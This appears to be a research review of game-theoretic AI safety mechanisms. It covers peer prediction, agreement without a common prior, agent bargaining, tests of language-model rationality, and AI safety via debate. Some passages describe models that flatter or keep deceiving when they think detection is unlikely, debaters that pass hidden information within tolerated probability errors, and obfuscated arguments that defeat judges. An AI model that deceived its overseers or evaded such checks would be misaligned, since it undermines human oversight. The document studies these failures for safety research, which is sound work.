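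In the first version, a player who reported M&M's earned $1.50 if a randomly chosen peer also reported M&M's and $0.10 otherwise. A player who reported gummy bears earned $1.20 if the peer also reported gummy bears and $0.30 otherwise. Honesty was an equilibrium worth $0.91 per round, but players could each earn $1.50 if they all reported M&M's every time. Later versions made such coordination less obvious, harder or less profitable.

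| Version | Pay if all are honest | Best pay from fixed reports | Games that settled on fixed reports | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 | 46%, all M&M's | 5% or less |
| 2. Both sweets pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all gummy bears | 5% or less |
| 3. Identical reports are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | 0 |
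| 4. Identical reports pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | 0 |

Each version had over 100 games of 20 or 30 rounds. The players could not talk to one another but saw a summary of earlier reports. In the second version, many players were honest at first and then noticed that gummy bears were slightly more common, which gave them something to coordinate on.

The fourth version is closest to Qiu and colleagues' scoring rule, because honesty pays more than having everyone give the same report. It stopped players from settling on identical reports, but only 16 per cent were honest throughout, and about a quarter ended up always reporting M&M's.

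Gao and colleagues also paid 411 people a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them reported honestly throughout. These people played alone, so the payment rule wasn't the only difference between them and the other players. Honesty also took no effort, whereas in real work an honest answer may require careful reading. The researchers conclude that peer prediction may be harmful when honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. The result matters for safety guarantees because it shows that a correct shared prior doesn't lead players to the honest equilibrium, even when that equilibrium pays better than giving identical reports.

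### Reaching agreement without a common prior

Perhaps people and AI models could resolve their differences by talking. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probability for some event, then those probabilities are equal.

The proof uses the common prior in one step. Let *K* be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and a robot, Rob. Alice's private information divides *K* into cases. Since her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same number, *a*, in every case. Averaging over the cases, her prior probability of the event given *K* is also *a*. By the same argument, Rob's prior probability given *K* equals his current probability, *r*. If Alice and Rob have the same prior, their prior probabilities given *K* are equal, so *a* = *r*.

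Two agents with different priors need not arrive at the same probability. If Alice starts out 90 per cent sure that a bridge is safe, Rob starts out 50 per cent sure, and neither has any private information, they can tell each other everything and still disagree.

Aumann's theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement takes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes a later result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for people who do share a prior. They can agree to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ), however complicated the subject is. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 messages, ignoring constant factors.

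Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior unlikely even between two humans. In the published version of the work, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication agreement takes without one. The results use these symbols:

- *M* is the number of tasks, each with one quantity to agree on.
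- *N* is the number of agents, including people.
- *D* is the number of possible states of the world in a task.
- ε is the largest difference that still counts as agreement.
- δ is the allowed probability of failing to agree.
- ν is the *prior distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between two agents' prior probabilities.

The table gives the bounds without constant factors. Each lower bound holds for the worst case, meaning that some tasks and priors require at least this much communication.

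| Method of communication | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any method | at least *MN*² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that leave agents' beliefs no further apart than a set fraction of ν | at least *MN*²(ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that first build a common prior and change beliefs only gradually | at least *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's own method | at most *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

For one task and two agents, the upper bound reduces to *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 40,000. But a situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states, so *D* is far larger. Under a common prior, 2,000 messages would be enough in the same situation. Nayebi concludes that developers should have AI systems agree with people on a small set of important values and focus on the states that matter most for safety, because covering everything is intractable.

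Nayebi's method relies on a lemma that if agents still disagree, at least one of them will learn something new from the others within a number of messages proportional to *N*. Each agent can learn something new at most *D* times, which gives the term *MN*²*D*. The lemma does not obviously cover Alice and Rob's disagreement about the bridge, where neither has anything left to reveal. They could agree only if one of them adopted a prior they don't hold or they received new evidence from outside.

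Nayebi also assumes that each agent honestly broadcasts what it expects, and sets strategic misreporting aside as a harder case. The bounds therefore show how much honest agents must communicate, but they give agents no reason to be honest. Peer prediction could provide one, but its exact guarantee requires a common prior, which Nayebi's agents lack.

The bound is much larger for agents with limited computing power. Even when two agents share a prior and are allowed to differ by as much as one half, Nayebi's formula gives a number of steps with more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take that long.

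*Tractable Agreement Protocols* proves that agreement can be much easier if the agents are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration replaces the assumptions of a common prior and perfect Bayesian reasoning. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) builds on this result to show when agents also combine what they know. Unlike a prior, calibration can be checked by an overseer against a record of forecasts. But this check only works if the outcomes eventually become known, and peer prediction is meant for questions where they don't.

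### Agents that bargain for different owners

Different priors are more dangerous when agents have conflicting goals. Suppose two companies each deploy an agent to bargain for them. One agent, the threatener, demands a payment and says it will do serious damage if the other agent, the target, refuses. The target cannot tell whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. The target would lose 30 by paying and 100 if the threatener did the damage.

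If the target thinks the threatener is committed with probability *p*, it expects to lose 100*p* by refusing, so it pays when *p* is above 0.3. A threatener that can commit itself will do so only if it expects the target to pay. With a common prior, both agents use the same *p*, so the threatener can predict the target's response and never has to carry out the threat. If *p* is 0.5, the threatener makes the threat and the target pays. If *p* is 0.2, the threatener expects a refusal and makes no threat.

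Now suppose the threatener uses 0.5 and assumes that the target does too, while the target uses 0.2. The threatener commits itself and expects to be paid, the target refuses, and the damage follows. Both agents have reasoned correctly from their own priors. Whether the two numbers fall on opposite sides of 0.3 matters more than how far apart they are. The guarantee against conflict therefore fails abruptly, and values of 0.31 and 0.29 lead to the same result.

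The companies might prevent this by agreeing in advance on how both agents calculate *p*. The agents could use data that both can see and the same measure of how well each possible value fits the data. The companies wouldn't need to agree on the rest of the agents' design, and could reserve this procedure for high-stakes encounters.

Averaging the agents' stated probabilities would not work. In the example, the average of 0.5 and 0.2 is 0.35, so the target would have to pay. The target could avoid paying by claiming a probability of zero, which would lower the average to 0.25. The threatener could respond by claiming certainty, which would raise the average to 0.5.

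The problem is most serious when companies can agree on only a little, since companies that could coordinate on everything might as well deploy a single agent. Even a shared prior may not be enough in that case. Two agents trained separately can each learn a strategy that works well within its own group, such as insisting on a particular division of gains, and still clash when they meet. The companies would have to agree on these conventions too. They would preferably do so before either knows which side its agent will be on, because every choice of *p* favours either the threatener or the target.

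## Do AI agents play the way the theorems assume?

In the last example, the threatener and the target each chose correctly given their beliefs. The other guarantees also rely on agents choosing correctly, and whether AI systems do so is a question for experiments. "Rational" can mean three things here:

- An agent has *coherent preferences* if a single ranking of outcomes explains its choices.
- It plays *best replies* if it picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given its preferences and beliefs.
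- It has *correct beliefs* if the probabilities it assigns to other agents' actions match what those agents do.

To bid its value in a second-price auction, an agent needs coherent preferences and must choose a best reply, but it doesn't need beliefs about its rival. Bidding half its value in a first-price auction requires those beliefs as well.

### Coherent preferences

Economists test coherence by watching how people spend a budget. Suppose an agent has $10 for apples and bananas. When apples cost $2 and bananas $1, it buys four apples and two bananas. When the prices swap, it buys two apples and four bananas. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left for more fruit, so no ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both choices.

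The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out loops like this one, of any length. A common way to score how close an agent comes to satisfying GARP is to shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the loop disappears. Here the loop disappears once the budgets fall below 80 per cent of their original size, so the agent scores 0.8 out of 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes giving language models a role, prices and an income, and checking whether their choices are consistent within that role.

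According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), Chen and colleagues documented in 2023 that successive GPT models behaved more rationally by textbook standards. Those models are long out of date. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, model version and subject, and do not show that a model has a stable utility function.

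In the broadest test, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Utility Engineering*) wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1 per cent in the largest. Newer models have since replaced all of those largest models.

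This is good evidence that the models' answers are orderly, but weaker evidence that their conduct is, because they only stated preferences and gave up nothing to get what they chose. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the two, even though its answers depended on the order, which should be irrelevant.

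Their fitted utilities also depend on the assumption that each outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next with a Gaussian distribution. The order of the outcomes doesn't depend much on this assumption, but the distances between their utilities do. If a model prefers *x* to *y* 99.9 per cent of the time, Gaussian noise implies a gap of 3.1 standard deviations, while the error curve from the off-switch game implies 3.8. A designer needs those distances to set rewards large enough to outweigh an agent's preferences.

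### Auctions, bargaining and guessing games

Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small Llama models in a second-price auction. In the basic version, three AI bidders valued the object at 40, 65 and 90, and each model played 30 trials. The bidder with the highest value won every time. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

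None of those errors mattered against a rival bidding 65. Against a rival bidding 80, however, a bid of 75 would have lost an object worth 90. An overseer who checked only whether the right bidder won would have missed the difference between the models. (People also misreport in truthful auctions, which is one reason economists look for mechanisms whose best strategy is obvious.)

The same models did worse at bargaining. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400 in total, and splitting both goods evenly is worth 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. When the agents negotiated freely, their deals averaged 75 to 76 per cent of the maximum. A formal protocol for making offers raised this to between 76 and 84 per cent.

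*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 comparisons of language models with people, mostly using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some used a guessing game. In a typical version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0, and the models came closer to this than people did.

Playing the equilibrium isn't always a best reply. When players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and a large group of people averages 30, the winning guess is about 20 and a player who picks 0 loses. A model that picks 0 in such a group has found the equilibrium but mispredicted what its opponents would guess.

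Other results in Teo's review depart from equilibrium. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people, although defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. Teo attributes the results that do match theory to models retrieving solutions from textbooks in their training data. If this is right, a model's play in familiar games is a poor guide to how it will behave in a newly designed safety mechanism.

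### A market of language models

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a classic experiment that the economist Vernon Smith ran with people in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade in a *double auction*, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each trader knows only its own limit, the most a buyer can pay or the least a seller can accept. The limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades.

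Struski and colleagues ran ten markets per model, each with five rounds of up to 300 turns. In the results below, spread is the standard deviation of prices around $2.00, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Spread in round 1 | Spread in round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Efficiency in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | $0.24 | $0.07 | 6 | not reported |
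| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.55 | $0.23 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.40 | $0.31 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.49 | $0.56 | 4.1 | 72% |

None of the model markets converged as well as the human one, and among the models, the smallest did best. The GPT-5.4 traders usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited until the gap between bids and asks had almost closed. Many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. When the other side of the market posted first, a GPT-5.4 trader making its side's first offer nearly always offered its own limit, which would have earned it nothing.

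A longer round might have allowed more trades, and the study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of model size. All three models date from early 2026 and have successors. Even so, the result is a warning for designers who borrow mechanisms because they work well with people. It also complicates oversight. Struski and colleagues point out that prices above the competitive level are weak evidence of collusion if honest AI traders don't reach that level either.

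### Games with high stakes

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about matters such as military escalation and medical malpractice. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and racing ahead while a rival faces the same choice. In 39 per cent of cases across all the games, the models failed to choose what was best for both players combined.

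This benchmark measures social benefit, which can conflict with rational play. The table shows how often some of the models made the socially best choice in two of the games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing ahead is a dominant strategy, so a perfectly rational player who cared only about the listed payoffs would score zero. Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to zero. In the *stag hunt*, a player does best to cooperate if the other player cooperates and to play safe if the other plays safe, so a low score there may reflect pessimism about the other player, which can be rational.

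Claude Opus 4.5 almost always chose the dominated action in the prisoner's dilemma. This may have been a mistake, but more probably the model gave weight to something besides its side's payoff. That is welcome in an arms race, but it makes a model harder to steer with rewards. If the agent in the earlier budget example gave the designer's reward only half the expected weight, half of its bias would remain.

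Incentives still influenced the models. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31 per cent. Newer models have since superseded all those tested.

### Beliefs about other agents

Poor play can come from a bad choice or a bad forecast. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated the two with a game of hide-and-seek. The model and a computer program each picked one of two options in each of 50 rounds. The seeker wins by matching the hider, and the hider wins by differing. Because the researchers wrote the program, they knew its beliefs about the model and its probability of picking each option.

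On recorded games, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions. When the researchers told it what the program believed, it chose the best action in 52. The model could use the program's belief when given it but struggled to infer it. When it had to report that belief from the history alone, its answers were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent.

Larger models and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Against a program that reasoned about how its opponent learns, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost about 5 points per match as seeker, and the 72-billion version lost 13.

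*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measured the beliefs of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models in small games with hidden information, such as a simplified form of poker. The probabilities the models stated differed from the equilibrium ones by an average of 0.25 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible gap). Assigning equal probability to every possibility would have given a gap of about 0.35. The Qwen and Mistral models' actions followed their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but OLMo's did not.

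An error of 0.25 is large for a safety guarantee. Under the bound given earlier, safe behaviour is certain to survive an error of that size only if its margin is more than half the range of payoffs. The comparison is imperfect, because the equilibrium probabilities are correct only if opponents play the equilibrium, and a model may not act on the beliefs it states.

Some mistaken beliefs reinforce themselves. *Tit-for-tat* is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that a model playing against tit-for-tat misjudged its opponent in almost half the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, when it was only copying the model's own defections.

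*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Models played the same game against 240 classical strategies, did as well as the best of them or better, and detected within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. However, a model can score well in a tournament and still misjudge particular opponents, and a safety mechanism may have to work with those opponents.

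### Does learning lead to equilibrium?

Agents that start with wrong beliefs may correct them through experience. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game will eventually play approximately an equilibrium if they update by Bayes' rule, choose best replies, and have a *grain of truth* in their priors. This last condition allows players to consider the true course of play very unlikely, but not impossible.

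The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. John Nachbar later showed that players often cannot keep a grain of truth while choosing best replies after every possible history, because the strategies they can learn to predict exclude the ones optimal players would use. In 2022, Thomas Norman avoided much of this problem by requiring players to predict and respond well only in situations that actually arise.

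*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts these results to language models. Kang accepts evidence that these models don't reliably maximise expected payoff. The agents in the theorem instead draw one hypothesis about their opponent at random, according to its current probability, and play a best reply to it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent's expected payoff falls short of the maximum by at most the probability that two such draws would differ. For an agent that gives one hypothesis 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, this bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The shortfall shrinks to zero as the evidence comes to favour one hypothesis.

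Kang proves that play then eventually comes as close as we like to an equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem requires that each agent's finite list of hypotheses include the opponent's true strategy, and that the evidence eventually rule out alternatives that would call for a different reply. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games agreed with the theory. Kang verified the learning condition for short lists of fixed strategies, which leave out some strategies that would be hard to tell apart.

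The theorem excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, where a player whose choice is predictable always loses. These games include hide-and-seek and the contest between an inspector deciding where to look and an agent deciding where to misbehave. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and even a single bad action before convergence may be unacceptable.

Even when play converges, the equilibrium may be poor. Suppose each player scores 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. The opponent defects in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the opponent always defects and a 10 per cent chance that it uses its actual strategy. The agent gives each round's score 80 per cent of the weight of the previous round's.

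The agent could test its belief by cooperating once. This would lower its payoff by 1 immediately but bring later gains worth about 7.7 if the opponent is a copier. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected gain is only about 0.77, so the agent never tries. Both sides defect forever, and the agent's predictions are perfect. Its belief contains a grain of truth, and the play matches an equilibrium, but each side earns 1 per round when it could have earned 3.

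### A trap that evidence does not open

That agent would have learned the truth from a single experiment, but an agent with a misspecified model may experiment often and still misread the results. *Epistemic Traps* illustrates this with a language model that can flatter a user or answer honestly, and then receives approval or disapproval. The agent assumes that flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, which rules out users who usually approve of both.

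Suppose users in fact approve of flattery 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent of the time. The agent counts every approved flattery and every disapproved honest answer as evidence that flattery works. If it flatters in a share *s* of its answers, its estimate settles at

θ = 0.6*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)

It then prefers flattery whenever θ is above one half, which happens when *s* is above 80 per cent.

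| Share of answers that flatter | Estimated approval of flattery | Estimated approval of honesty | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | flattering |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.45 | flattering |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.55 | honest |
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 | honest |

An agent that starts out flattering most users therefore keeps doing so, although honesty would win far more approval. Suppose one in ten of its answers is honest, and it observes users approving of 90 per cent of those. It still estimates the approval rate for honesty at 45 per cent, because flattering answers dominate its data. An agent that could estimate the approval rates for honesty and flattery separately would switch to honesty.

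Rewarding flattery less helps much more than rewarding honesty more. Even if users approved of every honest answer, an agent that flattered more than 83 per cent of the time would remain stuck flattering. But if the approval rate for flattery fell below one half while the rate for honesty stayed above it, the agent would end up honest wherever it started. If both rates were below one half, it would switch back and forth between honesty and flattery.

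In the paper's second model, an agent earns 10 by being honest, 100 by deceiving successfully, and −100 if it gets caught deceiving. The agent does better on average by deceiving if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. If it cannot believe that this chance is higher than 10 per cent, it will keep deceiving however often it gets caught, and better detection will not deter it.

*Epistemic Traps* concludes that strategic deception depends on the agent's possible beliefs instead of the size of the penalty, but its own formula shows that the penalty matters too. With a penalty of *F* for getting caught, the agent deceives only if it believes the chance of getting caught is below 90/(100 + *F*). A penalty above 800 lowers this threshold to less than 10 per cent, which deters an agent that puts the chance at 10 per cent. If the agent could not believe the chance was above 0.1 per cent,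 the penalty would have to exceed 89,900. If it thought detection was impossible, no penalty would work.

The paper also reports experiments on six model families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, all since superseded. Each model made 50 choices in a row and could see the results of the last ten. As the theory predicts, when approval was likely for both kinds of answer, some runs locked into flattery and others didn't. In the deception game, models with an overconfident outlook deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain.

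The experiments on deception are less convincing than those on flattery, because the researchers told the model which outlook to adopt. A model told to assume a low risk may be following its instructions. The results show that instructions can override repeated evidence of failure, but not that ordinary training produces beliefs this rigid.

### Allowing for some irrational agents

A designer can also stop assuming that everyone is rational. In 2006, Ittai Abraham and colleagues defined equilibria in which no group of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together, and up to *t* players can behave arbitrarily without harming the rest. If a mechanism has such an equilibrium, its designer doesn't need a theory of how the *t* faulty agents think.

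*Safe Equilibrium*, a 2023 proposal, uses a probability instead of a number of players. Each player assumes that its opponents are rational with a set probability and could do anything otherwise. This falls between playing an ordinary equilibrium strategy, which can turn out very badly against an irrational opponent, and always preparing for the worst, which is extremely cautious. The paper proves that a safe equilibrium always exists in games where players choose their strategies simultaneously, but that finding one is computationally hard.

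Suppose two AI agents can each adopt a safety practice that is worth 4 to each of them if both adopt it. An agent that adopts it alone gets 0, and an agent that doesn't adopt it gets 3 whatever the other does. Both adopting is a Nash equilibrium. But if an irrational partner might not adopt the practice, adopting it is worth only 4*r* in the worst case, where *r* is the probability that the partner is rational. Adopting is then at least as good as not adopting only if *r* is at least 75 per cent. If the practice works only when ten agents all adopt it, each agent needs the other nine to be rational. With the same payoffs and independent failures, *r* must be at least about 97 per cent.

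### Would more capable agents make the guarantees hold?

Another reply is that irrationality is temporary. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent preferences in larger models, and one study in Teo's review found that agents with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution in a bargaining game. But the larger GPT-5.4 traded less efficiently than its mini version, and the largest Qwen2.5 model lost more at hide-and-seek than the smallest. Greater capability seems to improve the coherence of preferences more reliably than it improves play against other agents. There are too few of these studies, and the models they tested are too old, to show how the strongest current systems would do.

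More rational agents would help only if the mechanism is right. In the earlier peer-scoring example, the score favoured honesty by 0.22 if an H-type agent held the belief the designer assumed, but favoured lying by 0.09 if the agent was instead 90 per cent sure that its peer was H. Suppose the agent is noisily rational, with the same error curve as the human in the off-switch game, so that a smaller β means fewer mistakes.

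| β | Honest reports if the designer is right about the belief | Honest reports if the belief is really 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 29% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 1% |

The most error-prone agent behaves almost the same way under the correct and the flawed design, so a designer who tested the mechanism on it would hardly notice the flaw. The most rational agent is almost perfectly honest under the correct design and almost never honest under the flawed one. Upgrading the model can therefore make a mechanism that seemed mediocre reliably produce lies. Albayaydh and Zhao similarly argue that when companies' agents negotiate with one another, replacing the underlying model could change every agent's incentives without any visible sign, so the companies would need to test the mechanism again after each upgrade.

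## Does the case for debate hold with limited debaters and judges?

Debate depends more on the agents being capable than the earlier mechanisms do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge about a question too hard for the judge to answer alone. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*: one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so the rules never force either debater to defend a falsehood.

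Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, so she doesn't have to weigh everything about Alaska and Bali.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the honest side has a winning strategy. Such a strategy works against every opponent, so debate avoids the problem that undermined peer scoring, where honesty depended on what each agent believed about the others. It makes three other assumptions:

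- Both debaters play optimally, however much computation that takes.
- The judge decides the final step correctly.
- The honest side can find the flaw in a false argument.

With these in place, Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a million and how many of those are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. In general, the theorem covers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs astronomical time.

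### A flaw that neither debater can find

Bob wins the argument about primes only if he knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In debates between people about physics problems, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate.

One of their examples uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows one of these claims must be false, but he can't say which without finding a factor, and no feasible computation can do that.

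Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw that neither side can locate. An honest debater who must challenge one step picks the flawed one with probability 1/1,000. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, because it takes ten rounds to get down to one step, and the probability of guessing the correct half every time is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With independent random challenges, a 95 per cent chance of exposing the flaw would require almost 3,000 debates, which is more work than checking all 1,000 steps.

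The judge can't solve this by being stricter. A correct argument with 1,000 steps looks almost identical to the flawed one, since nearly every step she might inspect is correct in both. If she accepts any argument in which nobody exposes a flaw, the liar nearly always wins. If she accepts only arguments she is confident in, honest debaters lose too. Even if she is 99.9 per cent sure of each step, and her doubts about the steps are independent, she should be only 37 per cent sure that all 1,000 are right.

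Barnes and Christiano explain that an expert often knows an answer through concepts and experience that don't match any argument a layperson could follow step by step. That expertise may not help the expert find the flaw in a step-by-step argument. They conclude that we can trust a debate only when the argument is small enough to be searched for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

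### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the need to search for a hidden flaw. One debater, Alice, writes out every step in a form that a person could check. The other, Bob, reads them all and names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time to beat a liar with unlimited computing power. Polynomial time means that the honest debater's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

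The protocol also allows for judges whose answers vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study, claiming a 75 per cent chance that a person would find it flawed. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. The honest side then wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over about 130 repetitions would raise this to 99 per cent.

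This version adds a stability condition, which requires that if every human answer's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most *K*ε. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². When a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to hold, *K* is about 1,000 and *K*² is a million, so the judge would need fewer judgements to check every step. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written draws about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. Constants in such proofs are often loose, and the theorem is useful mainly for showing how the number of judgements grows.

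The debaters must also predict human judgement accurately at every step, and Alice must be able to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of the argument a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own computation is short.

Debaters also have some freedom even when the verdict is correct. The judge rejects a stated probability only if its error is large enough (at least 1/600 for *K* = 1), so a debater can change its probabilities by less than this and still win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use these changes to pass on information unrelated to the question, and that the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

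### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice's reward is proportional to the size of the error she exposes.

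In the 1,000-step argument, Bob can say that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be false. He gives every step a probability of 99.9 per cent and the conclusion a probability of zero. If Alice says his number for some step is too low, she is almost certainly right, but the error is only 0.1 percentage points, so she gains almost nothing. Alice can't find the false step either, so Bob wins without identifying it.

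This protection has a drawback for honest provers, since Bob can also cast doubt on many steps of a true argument. Alice's argument must therefore be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that a majority do, and 1,000 when 1,000 steps must all be right. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, because the protocol still rejects false claims on average when stability doesn't hold.

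An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

The guarantee is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level. Suppose Alice uses three levels with ten subclaims each, ρ is 4, and we want her to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. The theorem then requires the following:

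- Her argument is stable, and she can answer every subclaim, on all but about one question in 12,800.
- Training brings her payoff to within about 0.00008 of the best achievable, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- Bob can use a computation with more than 10¹⁹ steps, each of which may consult Alice, before we account for the length of the question.

These conditions are sufficient, but they may not all be necessary. The second still matters for any real training process, because an honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/256. A slightly suboptimal debater could be dishonest much more often than the theorem allows.

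*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger result for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both debaters on each question, rather than only on average.

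Their example is a claim that a majority of papers support some assumption. If Alice says two-thirds of the papers support it when most don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive must not support it. If she says 50 out of 99 do, a single miscounted paper may be enough to make her claim of a majority false.

| Alice's false argument | Chance that one random check exposes it | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
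|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of papers agree | at least 1/4 | 11 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | at least 1/50 | 149 |
| All 1,000 steps are right | at least 1/1,000 | 2,995 |

With *d* levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so 191 debates give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. A full search with 99 subclaims at each level would cover almost a million subclaims.

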